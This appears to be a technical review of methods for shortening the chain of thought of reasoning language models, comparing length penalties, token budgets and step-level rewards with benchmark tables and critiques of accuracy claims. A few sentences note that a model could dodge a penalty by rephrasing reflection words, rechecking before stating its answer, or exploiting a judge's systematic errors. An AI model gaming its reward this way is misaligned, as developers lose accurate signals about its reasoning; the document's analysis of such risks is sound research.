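Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette ran an early trial of a length penalty on a reasoning model, rewarding correct answers more when they were shorter (*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, 2025). Jayabahu and Adeleke quote the results in *The Halt Vector* (2026). Responses to MATH problems became 36% shorter and accuracy fell by 2.2 points. On AIME 2024, a harder exam, responses became 27% shorter and accuracy fell by 4.0 points.

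Peng and colleagues' linear penalty instead reduced accuracy most on easy problems, but it also removed 87% of DeepScaleR's tokens there, compared with 22% on AIME 2025. Accuracy on easy problems seems to hold up under large cuts until almost no reasoning is left, while on hard problems it can fall after modest cuts. Newer methods try to avoid both losses by choosing more carefully which responses to penalise or by giving the model a token budget.

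### Penalising only problems the model has mastered

If a model solves a problem on every attempt, its longer solutions probably contain unnecessary text, since the shorter ones are also correct. Li, Duo and colleagues (2025) based a penalty on this idea in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* and used it to train MiMo-7B-RL, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from Xiaomi.

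The model writes eight rollouts per problem, and length affects the reward only if all eight are correct. In that case, rollouts up to the group's median length lose nothing, so the shortest has no advantage over others in the shorter half. The longest loses a full point, and those between the median and the longest lose a proportional amount.

As with other length penalties, the coefficient cancels when every answer is correct, so the strength of the pressure depends on how often the penalty applies. In the main run, mastered problems that carried the penalty made up 10% of each batch. The table tracks that run and reports accuracy on AIME, measured over 32 attempts per problem.

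| Training step | Reduction in length | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 18.8% | 0.3 points |
| 260 | 28.4% | 1.5 points |
| 330 | 34.2% | 2.5 points |
| 385 | 37.5% | 2.7 points |

The paper reports saving 20–40% of tokens with comparable or higher accuracy. In this run, saving the first 19% barely reduced accuracy, but doubling the saving lowered it by another 2.4 points. The developer also has to stop training in time, because in every run that continued long enough, the model ended up giving immediate wrong answers.

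Li, Duo and colleagues compared their method with DAPO's soft penalty, which they set to start at either 18,000 or 26,000 tokens for every problem. Both versions shortened responses more slowly than their method and gave a worse trade-off between length and accuracy. In a third comparison, they cut off responses to mastered problems at the target length instead of penalising them gradually. Training became unstable within 50 steps, responses got longer on average, and many contained a meaningless repeated pattern.

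In tests on two models, returning to a plain correctness reward after a short period of compression recovered the lost accuracy and eventually raised it slightly above the starting level, but gave up most of the reduction in length. The larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, produced responses 21% shorter after 15 steps of compression and lost less than a point of accuracy. After 145 steps with the plain reward, it had regained that accuracy, but its responses were only 10% shorter than at the start. A second round left accuracy more than a point above the starting level and responses 3% shorter. MiMo-7B-RL followed the same course and also ended about a point more accurate, with responses 3% shorter.

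Training on mathematics alone also shortened responses in other subjects. The next table gives results for a checkpoint that had lost three points on AIME.

| Benchmark | Change in accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | −1.7 points | −31.7% |
| MATH-500 | −0.8 | −41.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −0.4 | −34.8% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | −1.3 | −22.1% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | +1.1 | −33.4% |
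| IFEval (following instructions) | +0.9 | −22.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +3.7 | −31.8% |

Accuracy fell on all three mathematics and logic benchmarks. AIME 2024 is not in the list. If the three-point loss is an average over both AIME exams, like the paper's other AIME scores, accuracy on AIME 2024 must have fallen by about four points.

### SmartThinker: a target length for each problem

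The length penalty of Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, applies in almost the opposite cases. It estimates the length at which a problem's rollouts are most likely to be correct, and penalises only correct rollouts longer than that. The estimate assumes that the lengths of all rollouts, and those of the correct ones, each follow a bell curve:

optimal length = (σ²ₐ × μ_c − σ²_c × μₐ) / (σ²ₐ − σ²_c)

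Here μₐ and σₐ are the mean and standard deviation of length for all rollouts, and μ_c and σ_c are those for correct ones. If all rollouts average 6,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 3,000, and correct ones average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 2,000, the optimal length is 4,200. The formula applies when correct rollouts vary less in length than all rollouts do. The bell curve is at best a rough fit. When the researchers sampled 64 responses per olympiad problem, the lengths passed a strict statistical test for a bell curve on only 20% of the problems.

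SmartThinker sets the coefficient of its length penalty separately for each group of rollouts, so that no correct rollout gets a negative advantage. The coefficient is proportional to the share of wrong answers, so it falls to zero when every rollout is correct. SmartThinker therefore puts no length pressure on mastered problems, which are the only ones that Li, Duo and colleagues penalise. Both methods still shortened responses to easy and hard problems alike, so a model that learns to be brief on some problems probably becomes briefer on many others.

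| Model | Benchmark | Before | After SmartThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 84.9%, 5,420 tokens | 84.5%, 2,645 tokens |
| | AMC 2023 | 73.1%, 9,320 | 76.3%, 4,421 |
| | AIME 2025 | 24.2%, 15,199 | 25.0%, 8,431 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 92.3%, 3,928 | 93.0%, 2,753 |
| | AMC 2023 | 91.9%, 6,634 | 90.0%, 4,118 |
| | AIME 2025 | 35.0%, 14,829 | 40.8%, 9,277 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | MATH-500 | 97.0%, 6,680 | 96.6%, 3,488 |
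| | AMC 2023 | 99.4%, 10,777 | 98.8%, 5,992 |
| | AIME 2025 | 69.2%, 21,662 | 71.7%, 13,761 |

AMC 2023 is a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, which are easier than AIME. On AIME 2025, all three models used 36–45% fewer tokens and scored higher.

Those gains were measured on only 30 problems with four attempts at each, so one correct answer is worth 0.8 points. The smallest model went from 29 correct answers to 30, the 4-billion-parameter model from 83 to 86, and the 7-billion-parameter model from 42 to 49. Chance alone could produce even the largest of these gains, since the standard error of that difference is up to six points.

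Part of the shortening may also come from the 8,000-token limit on reasoning during training rather than from the estimated optimum. That limit was about half of what R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B normally wrote on AIME 2025, a strong incentive to be brief. Every variant in the ablation had a length reward, so no run shows the effect of the limit alone. The variant with a fixed coefficient shortened responses the most, to an average of 3,644 tokens compared with SmartThinker's 5,169, and was 4.4 points less accurate.

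### One penalty for every problem, or a budget for each

SmartThinker and the mastery rule are both based on the assumption that a penalty works better if it accounts for each problem's difficulty. Jayabahu and Adeleke tested this assumption on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and found little support for it.

The first step was to measure how much text could be saved. The model's confidence in its answer, as measured by a probe, levelled off after about 1,650 tokens in the median rollout, but the same rollouts went on to about 3,700. On the problems used for development, continuing past the best stopping point turned a right answer wrong 21.0% of the time and corrected a wrong one 5.1% of the time. Stopping at the best point would have raised accuracy from 66.4% to 82.3%, but finding that point requires the reference answer.

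The per-problem budget began at the median length of the model's own correct answers. During training, it fell towards the earliest point at which the model could be interrupted and still answer correctly. The global penalty lowered the reward for longer answers. The table shows results on AMC problems, with eight attempts per problem and a limit of 16,000 tokens.

| Training | Accuracy | Average reasoning tokens | Change in tokens |
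|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 6,280 | |
| Global length penalty | 80.3% | 5,911 | −5.9% |
| Best per-problem budget | 83.0% | 5,996 | −4.5% |
| Per-problem budget, full training set | 79.2% | 6,264 | −0.3% |

Jayabahu and Adeleke conclude that the simple penalty beat every per-problem budget. It did reduce length the most, but the best budget came within 85 tokens of it and was 2.7 points more accurate. They put the sampling error at about four points, so the accuracy difference could be due to chance. The finding that both methods saved few tokens is better supported.

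Nearly all the reduction in length came from the longest responses. Under the global penalty, the average length fell but the median grew by 7.7%. The largest cut was in rollouts where the model seemed to have the correct answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. These made up 6.6% of all rollouts, and the text after the point where the model seemed to have the answer shrank from 6,369 tokens to 2,289.

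The explanation offered for the small effect is that a single reward for thousands of tokens doesn't identify where the model should have stopped. That may be partly right, but other penalties shortened this model's responses far more. SmartThinker shortened them by 38% on AMC 2023, though with different rewards, training problems and limits. The small effect is therefore evidence about these runs rather than about all rewards based on the final outcome.

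### Hard caps: ThinkPrune

A token budget sets a limit or target instead of penalizing each token. The simplest way to enforce one is to interrupt the model at the limit and make it answer, which requires no training but lowers accuracy. When Hu and colleagues stopped R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B after 4,000 tokens of reasoning, its score fell from 84.9% to 71.4% on MATH-500 and from 24.2% to 11.7% on AIME 2025. A model that wasn't trained with a limit may still be restating the problem when it is interrupted.

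Training can prepare a model for a token limit. In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept DeepSeek's correctness reward and added a token cap, which they also stated in the prompt. The training program discards everything beyond the cap before it checks the answer, so a correct solution that finishes one token late scores 0. The model learns to finish early, but the reward teaches it to guess well when it is about to run out of tokens only by giving the full point to a lucky guess within the cap.

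The token cap fell in stages from 4,000 to 3,000 and then 2,000. The method allowed some loss of accuracy, since a checkpoint qualified if its accuracy on the 2022 and 2023 AIME exams was no more than 10% below the original model's, in relative terms. Each new stage started from the previous stage's qualifying checkpoint with the shortest responses.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | After the 2,000-token stage |
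|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 82.9%, 5,560 tokens | 83.2%, 1,938 tokens |
| | AMC 2023 | 70.3%, 10,030 | 73.2%, 3,039 |
| | AIME 2024 | 29.4%, 15,484 | 27.1%, 5,631 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | MATH-500 | 88.5%, 3,084 | 86.9%, 1,881 |
| | AMC 2023 | 81.2%, 5,202 | 79.4%, 2,963 |
| | AIME 2024 | 40.3%, 9,463 | 36.5%, 5,301 |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 95.1%, 4,289 | 93.8%, 2,162 |
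| | AMC 2023 | 97.5%, 7,442 | 95.9%, 3,441 |
| | AIME 2024 | 78.8%, 13,822 | 72.5%, 7,631 |

At test time the models could write up to 32,768 tokens, and on AIME they used far more than 2,000. Hou and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models could still think at length about hard problems. Output length nevertheless fell by similar proportions on easy and hard problems, with the smallest model's falling 65% on MATH-500 and 64% on AIME. Accuracy fell more on the hard problems, with QwQ-32B losing 1.3 points on MATH-500 and 6.3 on AIME.

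Lowering the cap gradually helped DeepScaleR but not QwQ-32B. DeepScaleR averaged 63.2% over the three benchmarks above and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, compared with 61.7% when training went straight to a cap of 2,000 tokens. During QwQ-32B's training, accuracy on AIME stayed near its original level while average response length fell from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000, but it dropped sharply as responses got even shorter.

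The tightest cap looks worse in an independent test on AIME 2025. Hu and colleagues ran the published versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B four times on each problem. The original model got 29 of 120 attempts right, while the versions with caps of 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens got 27, 24 and 20. The drop from 29 to 27 means nothing by itself, but the steady decline fits the accuracy losses of stronger models on AIME 2024.

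One possible reason a cap worked in ThinkPrune but failed in the truncation experiment with MiMo-7B-RL is that ThinkPrune's limit was easier for the model to anticipate. ThinkPrune stated the limit in the prompt and kept it the same for every problem within a stage. The truncation experiment set its target from each problem's latest rollouts, so the model had no direct way to predict it. The two projects also used different models and algorithms, and neither tested this explanation.

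### Target lengths in the prompt: L1

A fixed cap produces a model with one level of brevity. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, wanted users to choose the level themselves, so they added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each training problem. The targets varied at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens. The first version, L1-Exact, used this reward:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target − length|

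A response that misses its target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3 from its reward, whether it is too long or too short. If the target is 4,000 tokens and the model solves the problem in 500, it gets 1 for the correct answer minus 1.05 for the missed length. The total of −0.05 is slightly less than the 0 it would get for a wrong answer of exactly 4,000 tokens. This version therefore trains the model to use the whole budget as well as to stay within it.

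Further training produced L1-Max, which treats the token budget as an upper limit. Only correct answers are rewarded. The reward is 0.5 for answers that end exactly at the limit, up to 1 for shorter ones, and gradually less for longer ones. A correct answer slightly over the limit therefore still gets some reward, unlike in ThinkPrune.

The starting model for L1 was DeepScaleR, whose developers had trained it with a context of 24,000 tokens. For a fair comparison, Aggarwal and Welleck also trained DeepScaleR further with L1's 4,000-token limit but no length targets. L1-Exact scored about 1% below this version, mostly because of AIME, and L1-Max matched it. Response lengths were on average within about 3% of the target in mathematics and within 20–40% in other subjects.

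L1's advantage was clearest at small budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, where it scored 20 to 25 points higher than forced stopping. At about 720 tokens per response, L1-Max averaged 46.2% across four mathematics benchmarks, while an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size reached 41.0% with slightly more text. L1 made the tradeoff between length and accuracy controllable, but accuracy still rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each halving of the budget lowered accuracy by about the same number of points.

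At least one developer used the method to train its own model. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), from the Korean company NAVER, describes about 300 training steps with the exact reward followed by about 100 with the maximum version. The targets were five fixed lengths from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, which allowed much longer reasoning than the original experiment did.

### Alternating budgets: Kimi K2.5

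Training under a tight token budget can leave a model unable to benefit from a larger one later. Moonshot AI calls this length-overfitting, and *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a remedy named Toggle. Training alternates between phases that reward the model for finishing within a budget and phases that let it reason at full length, so that it also practices using extra tokens on problems that need them.

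Moonshot reports that Toggle reduced output by 25–30% with negligible loss of performance. Toggle's unconstrained phases could matter, since ThinkPrune's losses on AIME grew as successive stages tightened the cap with no return to longer reasoning. However, a single range for the reduction in output doesn't show whether performance fell more on the hardest problems than on the rest.

### A production comparison: DeepSeek-V3.2 and Speciale

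In December 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2 for general use and V3.2-Speciale, a version of the same model with a weaker length penalty, for the hardest reasoning. DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2 gives scores for both, with average output in thousands of tokens.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1%, 16,000 tokens | 96.0%, 23,000 tokens |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4%, 7,000 | 85.7%, 12,000 |
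| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.1%, 21,000 | 30.6%, 35,000 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | rating 2386, 42,000 | rating 2701, 77,000 |

Speciale, trained with a weaker length penalty than V3.2, scored higher on every benchmark compared, and its outputs were 44% to 83% longer. The comparison can't isolate the penalty's effect because the training data also differed. Speciale was trained only on reasoning tasks, while V3.2 was also trained as a general assistant and agent. Speciale's training also used the data and reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2, an earlier model for mathematical proofs. Still, DeepSeek chose the stricter penalty for its main product to balance performance against cost, which suggests that its researchers expected to lose some accuracy.

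### How to read a claim of no accuracy loss

Averages can hide losses on hard problems. Under ThinkPrune, QwQ-32B's mean score over four benchmarks fell by 3.2 points, while its AIME score fell by twice as much. Pooling all the MATH-500 and AIME problems would show a drop of only 1.6 points, because 500 of the 530 problems come from MATH-500, the easier set. Easy benchmarks are also less likely to reveal a loss, since a model that solves nearly every problem can lose some ability and still solve most of them.

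A gain on one benchmark can offset losses on the others. In the seven-benchmark table for MiMo-7B-RL, the average change in accuracy is +0.2 points, but without LiveCodeBench it is −0.4. Li, Duo and colleagues explain that LiveCodeBench scores rose because about 18% of the responses that had run over the length limit now finished within it and received full credit. Someone who runs the model with the same limit does get more working programs. But the gain isn't evidence that the reasoning improved, and a higher limit might have produced it without any training.

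A token limit during evaluation can also lower the baseline's accuracy. L1's evaluation stopped at 8,000 tokens, while DeepScaleR averaged 9,463 on AIME 2024 when Hou and colleagues let it continue. L1-Max therefore matched a version of DeepScaleR already adapted to short responses, and the original model with its full budget is a stronger baseline. The 16,000-token limit has a similar effect in *The Halt Vector*, where R1-Distill-Qwen-7B failed to finish its reasoning in 31–38% of its AIME attempts. This limit also makes the baseline look less wasteful, because an endless loop counts as only 16,000 tokens.

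Jayabahu and Adeleke train the model's internal activations to imitate a signal that makes it stop, as an alternative to a length penalty. The method, fitted on 24 problems, cut reasoning tokens by 20–24% on five test sets, while accuracy changed by −2.0 to +2.7 points. Unfinished responses on AIME fell to 6–9%, so the best result, on AIME 2025, could come partly from responses that now reach an answer.

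The choice of starting model matters as much as the limit. Peng and colleagues' run without a penalty showed that ordinary reinforcement learning still improves distilled models such as R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. If accuracy is unchanged after training with a penalty, the penalty may therefore have cancelled a gain. In ThinkPrune, the distilled model's average rose by 0.6 points, while that of DeepScaleR, the same model after reinforcement learning, fell by 2.5.

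Distilled models often loop, which makes tokens easy to save. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* reports that a length penalty halved their output with little or no loss of accuracy. But repetition accounted for more than 60% of the wrong answers from one 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on long DeepSeek traces, and cutting those responses short saves thousands of tokens each without losing any correct answers. The same penalty might save much less in a model that seldom loops.

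The early part of the MiMo-7B-RL run has the strongest support among the larger claims. The model had already been through reinforcement learning, the test was AIME rather than an easy benchmark, and each score came from 32 attempts per problem. The 0.3-point loss that accompanied the 19% token saving is within sampling error. The researchers chose that stopping point using the same exams they report, so the loss might be slightly larger on a fresh exam. Their broader claim of savings of up to 40% with comparable accuracy does not hold on AIME.

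ThinkPrune's claim holds for the distilled model on easier problems, where accuracy stayed level with about 65% fewer tokens, but not for either model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. SmartThinker passes the check for averages because its AIME scores did not fall on any of the three models. Four attempts per problem are enough to rule out a collapse in accuracy but could miss a loss of a few points. Testing whether the length reward caused the reported improvements would require a control trained under the same 8,000-token limit without that reward.

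## Penalties set by judges and by scoring single steps

A length penalty counts only tokens, so it penalizes a useful second check as much as one that adds nothing. Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026) start from this problem in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, and several other groups now penalize particular parts of a chain of thought instead of its total length.

Penalizing token count can also break reasoning into fragments. In *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*, Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with different penalties and counted the segments in its responses. A segment is a stretch of reasoning between words that typically open a new step. Without a penalty, the model averaged 27 segments per response. With two penalties based on token length, it averaged 52 and 142, most of them very short. The model with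 142 segments, trained with an adaptation of L1's reward, also wrote longer responses than the model with no penalty (5,009 tokens against 3,513). *Beyond Token Length* (2025) warns of the opposite failure, in which a model under a token penalty eventually drops its reasoning altogether.

### Before and after the first answer

Hong, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Overthinking*, split each correct response at the first sentence that contains the correct answer. They call everything after that sentence external redundancy, and measure it as a share *E* of the whole chain of thought. Internal redundancy is repetition before the answer. To measure it, they slide a window over the sentences, convert each window's text into a vector that represents its meaning, and average the similarity *I* between neighbouring windows. The reward is:

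reward = S(I) × (1 − E) for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one

S stays close to 1 until *I* reaches 0.5 and then drops steeply, to 0.88 at 0.6 and 0.50 at 0.7. A correct response with a similarity of 0.7 and 40% of its text after the answer would earn 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

The similarity score is a rough measure. In Hong and colleagues' analysis, each window covers 10% of the sentences and starts 5% further on than the previous one, so neighbouring windows share half their text and look alike even if no idea repeats. Human-written solutions scored well above zero, which Hong and colleagues suggest may be because sound reasoning needs some redundancy, but the overlap could explain much of that score. The measure can also miss a model that returns to a failed idea after a long calculation, because it never compares distant windows. A semantic loop that never reaches an answer scores 0, the same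 as any other failure.

Hong and colleagues tested which kind of redundancy is safe to remove by training DeepScaleR. They chose a model whose accuracy had already levelled off so that ordinary gains from reinforcement learning would not hide a drop in accuracy. They applied the external penalty first, then the internal one.

| Stage | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 87.8%, 1,437 tokens | 87.7%, 2,593 tokens | 41.1%, 7,561 tokens |
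| After external penalty | 87.2%, 959 | 87.6%, 1,970 | 41.0%, 6,681 |
| Internal penalty, similarity at 0.76 | 87.2%, 762 | 86.7%, 1,758 | 38.4%, 6,555 |
| Internal penalty, similarity at 0.60 | 85.4%, 345 | 83.5%, 1,247 | 34.7%, 4,810 |

Cutting text after the answer reduced token use by 12% to 33% with almost no loss of accuracy. The second stage, which cut repetition before the answer, lowered AIME accuracy by 6.3 points. That stage also halved the maximum response length to 8,000 tokens, close to what the model normally wrote on AIME. No run tested the tighter limit alone, so some of the loss may come from the limit.

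Chang and colleagues target nearly the same text, but they define it by the model's own final answer, right or wrong. The answer-stable tail is everything in the chain of thought after that answer first appears. In about 96% of its responses on MATH-500, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B ended with the first answer it had reached. Across six benchmarks, the tail took up 40% of its reasoning when the answer was right and 43% when it was wrong. Chang and colleagues therefore penalize only the rechecking of a finished answer, not checks made during the derivation. A correct response earns 1 minus 0.0002 for each token in the tail, so the average tail of 1,400 tokens lowers the reward by 0.28.

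Training with this reward shortened the model's responses by 53% and raised its average accuracy over five benchmarks by about 7 points. Most of that gain probably comes from more responses finishing within the evaluation's limit of 8,192 tokens. The original model hit that limit in 351 of its 480 attempts at AIME 2024. On MATH-500, where few responses hit the limit, accuracy fell slightly, from 85.1% to 84.7%.

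Both penalties depend on specific text, but every token in a response still shares one advantage. Rewarding a correct answer therefore also reinforces the needless text after it, as *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, and penalizing long text after the answer makes the good derivation before it less likely. A model might also avoid the penalty by rechecking its work before it states the answer, though the large drop in total length suggests this was not common.

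### Reflection words and segments

Another approach penalizes signs of hesitation. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, count words and phrases such as "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "double-check". Their method, ARLCP, rewards a correct answer as follows:

reward = 1 − α₁ × f(reflection words) − α₂ × f(length)

The function f compares a response with the other correct rollouts for the same problem and gives a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average response. The weight α₁ is 0.05 for a response with up to 40 reflection words, 0.10 for 41 to 80, and 0.15 for more than 80. The two weights add up to 0.2, so every correct answer receives a reward of at least 0.8. As with the tail penalty, the deduction applies to the whole response.

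The table shows average changes over five mathematics benchmarks for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The first three runs used RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Training | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Both penalties | +5.8 points | −53.1% |
| Reflection penalty only | +5.6 | −29.6% |
| Length penalty only | +1.4 | −58.1% |
| Both penalties, with GRPO | −2.7 | −65.2% |

The reflection penalty seems to help, since the model trained with both penalties was 4.4 points more accurate than the one trained with only the length penalty, at a similar length. The comparison isn't exact, because the weights also differed. Yu and colleagues did not include a run without penalties, so the results don't show whether the penalties raised accuracy above what plain reinforcement learning would have achieved. The failure with GRPO fits the earlier arithmetic, in which small coefficients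 cancel when every answer in a group is correct.

The word list also includes "but", "however" and "check", so "but x is positive" counts as reflection. A model could lower its count by choosing other words. The reflection penalty alone cut length by 30%, so the model evidently did more than substitute words, but the count doesn't measure whether the lost text was useless. Yeo and colleagues treated one of the same words, "alternatively", as a sign of healthy exploration.

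Song and colleagues' Group Relative Segment Penalization (GRSP) penalizes the number of segments instead. It sorts segments into five groups by length and compares the count in each group with the counts in other rollouts for the same problem. Extra segments lower the reward of the whole response, and the shortest segments carry 1.2 times the weight of the longest. The penalty is meant to encourage fewer, longer steps.

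GRSP reduced the average number of segments from 27 to 21 but saved few tokens. Adding it to GRPO shortened responses by 6% and lowered accuracy from 64.9% to 64.6%. Adding it to REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, shortened responses by 1%. Savings were larger on the hardest test set, at 5% to 8%, where accuracy rose by 1.4 points with REINFORCE and fell by 1.6 points with GRPO. When Song and colleagues reversed the weights to favour short segments, training collapsed with REINFORCE but not with GRPO. Since the weights differ by at most 20%, the collapse could be a peculiarity of one run.

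### Scoring steps by their effect on the answer

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SWAP, a method that measures how much each reasoning step helps. SWAP cuts the chain of thought into steps of about 350 tokens. After each step, it calculates the probability the model would assign to the correct answer if it had to answer at that point. The step's gain is the increase in the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the answer's tokens. A step earns credit only if it raises the probability above its previous highest value.

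A correct response also carries a penalty if it is longer than the median correct response in its group. The excess length sets the total:

total penalty = (length − median) / median

SWAP then divides the total penalty among the steps, giving each a share proportional to exp(−gain/τ), where τ controls how much smaller the shares of helpful steps are. For a correct response of 1,050 tokens in a group with a median of 700, the total penalty is 0.5. If its three steps have gains of 2, 0 and 0, and τ is 1, their penalties are 0.03, 0.23 and 0.23. Each token then receives the sum of the rewards for its own step and all later ones, which is +1.50 in the first step, −0.47 in the second and −0.23 in the third, before scaling. The second step is discouraged most because stopping before it would have avoided both steps that gained nothing.

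Scoring each step by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer comes closer than any count to separating useful checks from empty ones. A check that finds an error raises that probability and earns credit, while one that confirms a correct answer usually doesn't. The training program needs the reference answer to compute these scores, and the model doesn't have that answer when it is deployed.

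The next table gives averages over five benchmarks for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Length penalty on the whole response | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Credit for steps, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Credit for steps, penalty spread evenly | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| SWAP | 53.4% | 3,486 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from crediting helpful steps. Directing the penalty at unhelpful steps saved another 25% of tokens compared with spreading it evenly, at the same average accuracy. On AIME 2025, SWAP was 2.1 points less accurate than the version with the evenly spread penalty, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy on hard problems was also the most sensitive to the weight on step rewards, and accuracy on AIME fell sharply when Li, Li and colleagues raised that weight from their setting of 0.3 to more than about 0.4.

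Chen and colleagues use a small text classifier to label the function of each passage. They modify a method that already penalizes selected tokens, reducing the penalty by up to 10% for passages that work out what the problem requires and raising it by 10% for passages that repeat an earlier sentence exactly. Responses became 3.1% shorter and accuracy stayed at 62.1%. The repetition rule alone reduced average length only from 7,188 tokens to 7,178. Adjustments this small were unlikely to have a large effect, so the results are little evidence of what larger ones would do.

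### A judge with a rubric

All these methods were tested on accuracy and length rather than loop rates, but Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured looping in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*. They compared two ways of using a judge, a language model that grades responses during training against a rubric, which is a checklist written for each problem. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics for about 16,500 problems after comparing correct and flawed solutions.

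Rubrics as Rewards (RaR) combines the judge's verdicts into one score for the whole response. Xie and colleagues had a model assess each step in 1,000 solutions and found that a single score often misrepresents individual steps. In responses with a correct answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in responses with a wrong answer, 49.9% were correct.

Their own method, Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards (SRaR), works as follows:

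1. The model writes its solution under numbered step headings.
2. The judge decides whether the response meets each rubric item, and which step the item belongs to. Items describe recommended steps, known mistakes, or optional extras such as an alternative solution.
3. Recommended steps share a reward of 0.8, extras share 1.0, and mistakes share a penalty of 1.0. With four recommended steps on the list, each is worth 0.2.
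4. The training program compares each step's total with the totals for the same step number in other rollouts, and adds the result to the advantage of every token in that step.
5. The usual advantage for a correct answer still applies to the whole response.

Comparing steps by number is crude, because step 3 in one solution may cover the same reasoning as steps 2 to 5 in another. Even so, Qwen3-8B, run without its built-in thinking mode, averaged 72.5% accuracy over six benchmarks with SRaR, 69.0% with RaR and 67.3% with a correctness reward under DAPO.

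To measure looping, Xie and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of the 30 problems on AIME 2025, or 960 per model. They counted a response as looping if it met any of four criteria:

- more than 20 self-correction phrases
- the heading for step 1 more than once
- repeated step headings
- more than 10% duplicate paragraphs

| Model | Loop rate | Self-correction phrases per response | Accuracy otherwise | Accuracy when looping |
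|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 56.8% | 0.9 | 16.1% | 25.9% |
| RaR | 48.1% | 25.4 | 53.4% | 24.2% |
| SRaR | 26.5% | 14.8 | 52.8% | 42.5% |

RaR and SRaR were about equally accurate on responses that didn't loop. SRaR's advantage in this sample therefore comes from having fewer looping responses and getting more of them right. The low accuracy of RaR's looping responses doesn't prove that looping caused the errors, since hard problems make both looping and errors more likely.

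In one example, both models failed on a geometry problem. The RaR model kept restarting its calculation until it ran out of space, while the SRaR model answered 58 instead of 60.

### Looping or style?

The untrained model's results suggest that the four criteria do not all measure the same thing. It averaged 0.9 self-correction phrases per response, so at most about 4% of its responses could have contained more than 20. Repeated headings or paragraphs must therefore account for nearly all of its 56.8% loop rate. The responses flagged as looping were more accurate than the rest, and some may just have had untidy formatting.

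After RaR training, responses averaged 25 self-correction phrases, which is above the threshold, so the phrase count probably accounts for many more of the flags than before. The fall from 56.8% to 48.1% may therefore hide a change in why responses were flagged. Xie and colleagues report only the combined rate, not the rate for each criterion.

The phrase count also can't distinguish responses that use "wait" 25 times while making progress from those that use it as often about the same equation. SRaR's responses flagged as looping were right 42.5% of the time, which Xie and colleagues take as a sign of productive reflection. If they are right, the detector labels some good reasoning as looping, much as n-gram detectors flag ordinary algebra. Phrases such as "wait" may still be useful as a warning of verbatim loops, since Duan and colleagues found them unusually often in the stage before one.

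The evaluation also used a strong presence penalty of 1.5 during decoding, which may have suppressed verbatim loops in all three models. The fall from 48.1% to 26.5% is good evidence that SRaR's responses restart and correct themselves less than RaR's, but it doesn't show how often either model would loop without the penalty.

### Errors, costs and pleasing the judge

Two of the paper's authors checked the judge's decisions on 664 rubric items. They agreed with it 89.3% of the time on whether a response met an item, and 80.7% of the time on which step the item belonged to. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, the judge gives the right verdict on the right step about 72% of the time. When it graded the same responses repeatedly, its verdicts matched 98% of the time, so most of its errors are probably systematic. Averaging repeated verdicts would not remove such errors, and a model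 in training can learn to exploit them.

A stronger judge may not help much. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B as judge, SRaR's average accuracy was 71.0%, which is 1.5 points lower than with the larger judge but still above RaR's. Xie and colleagues do not report loop rates for the alternative judges.

Even finding where an answer first appears is difficult for a model. The one Chang and colleagues trained for this task picked the exact sentence in 66.4% of 500 test cases, though most of its misses were close. Using simple rules instead gave slightly better results in training, especially on AIME, where the long responses seemed to confuse the model. Hong and colleagues reduced the problem by training only on questions whose answers were numbers of at least two digits.

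Scoring every step also takes computing time. SRaR calls the judge for every rollout. With 8 rollouts for each of 128 problems per update, 200 updates need about 205,000 calls. Xie and colleagues list the added time as a limitation but don't say how long it is. SWAP needs no judge, but the model has to score the correct answer up to 25 times per rollout. Chen and colleagues used one of their five GPUs to run a judge that located the answer. Liquid AI avoided calling a judge throughout reinforcement learning by using it only beforehand, to choose preferred responses.

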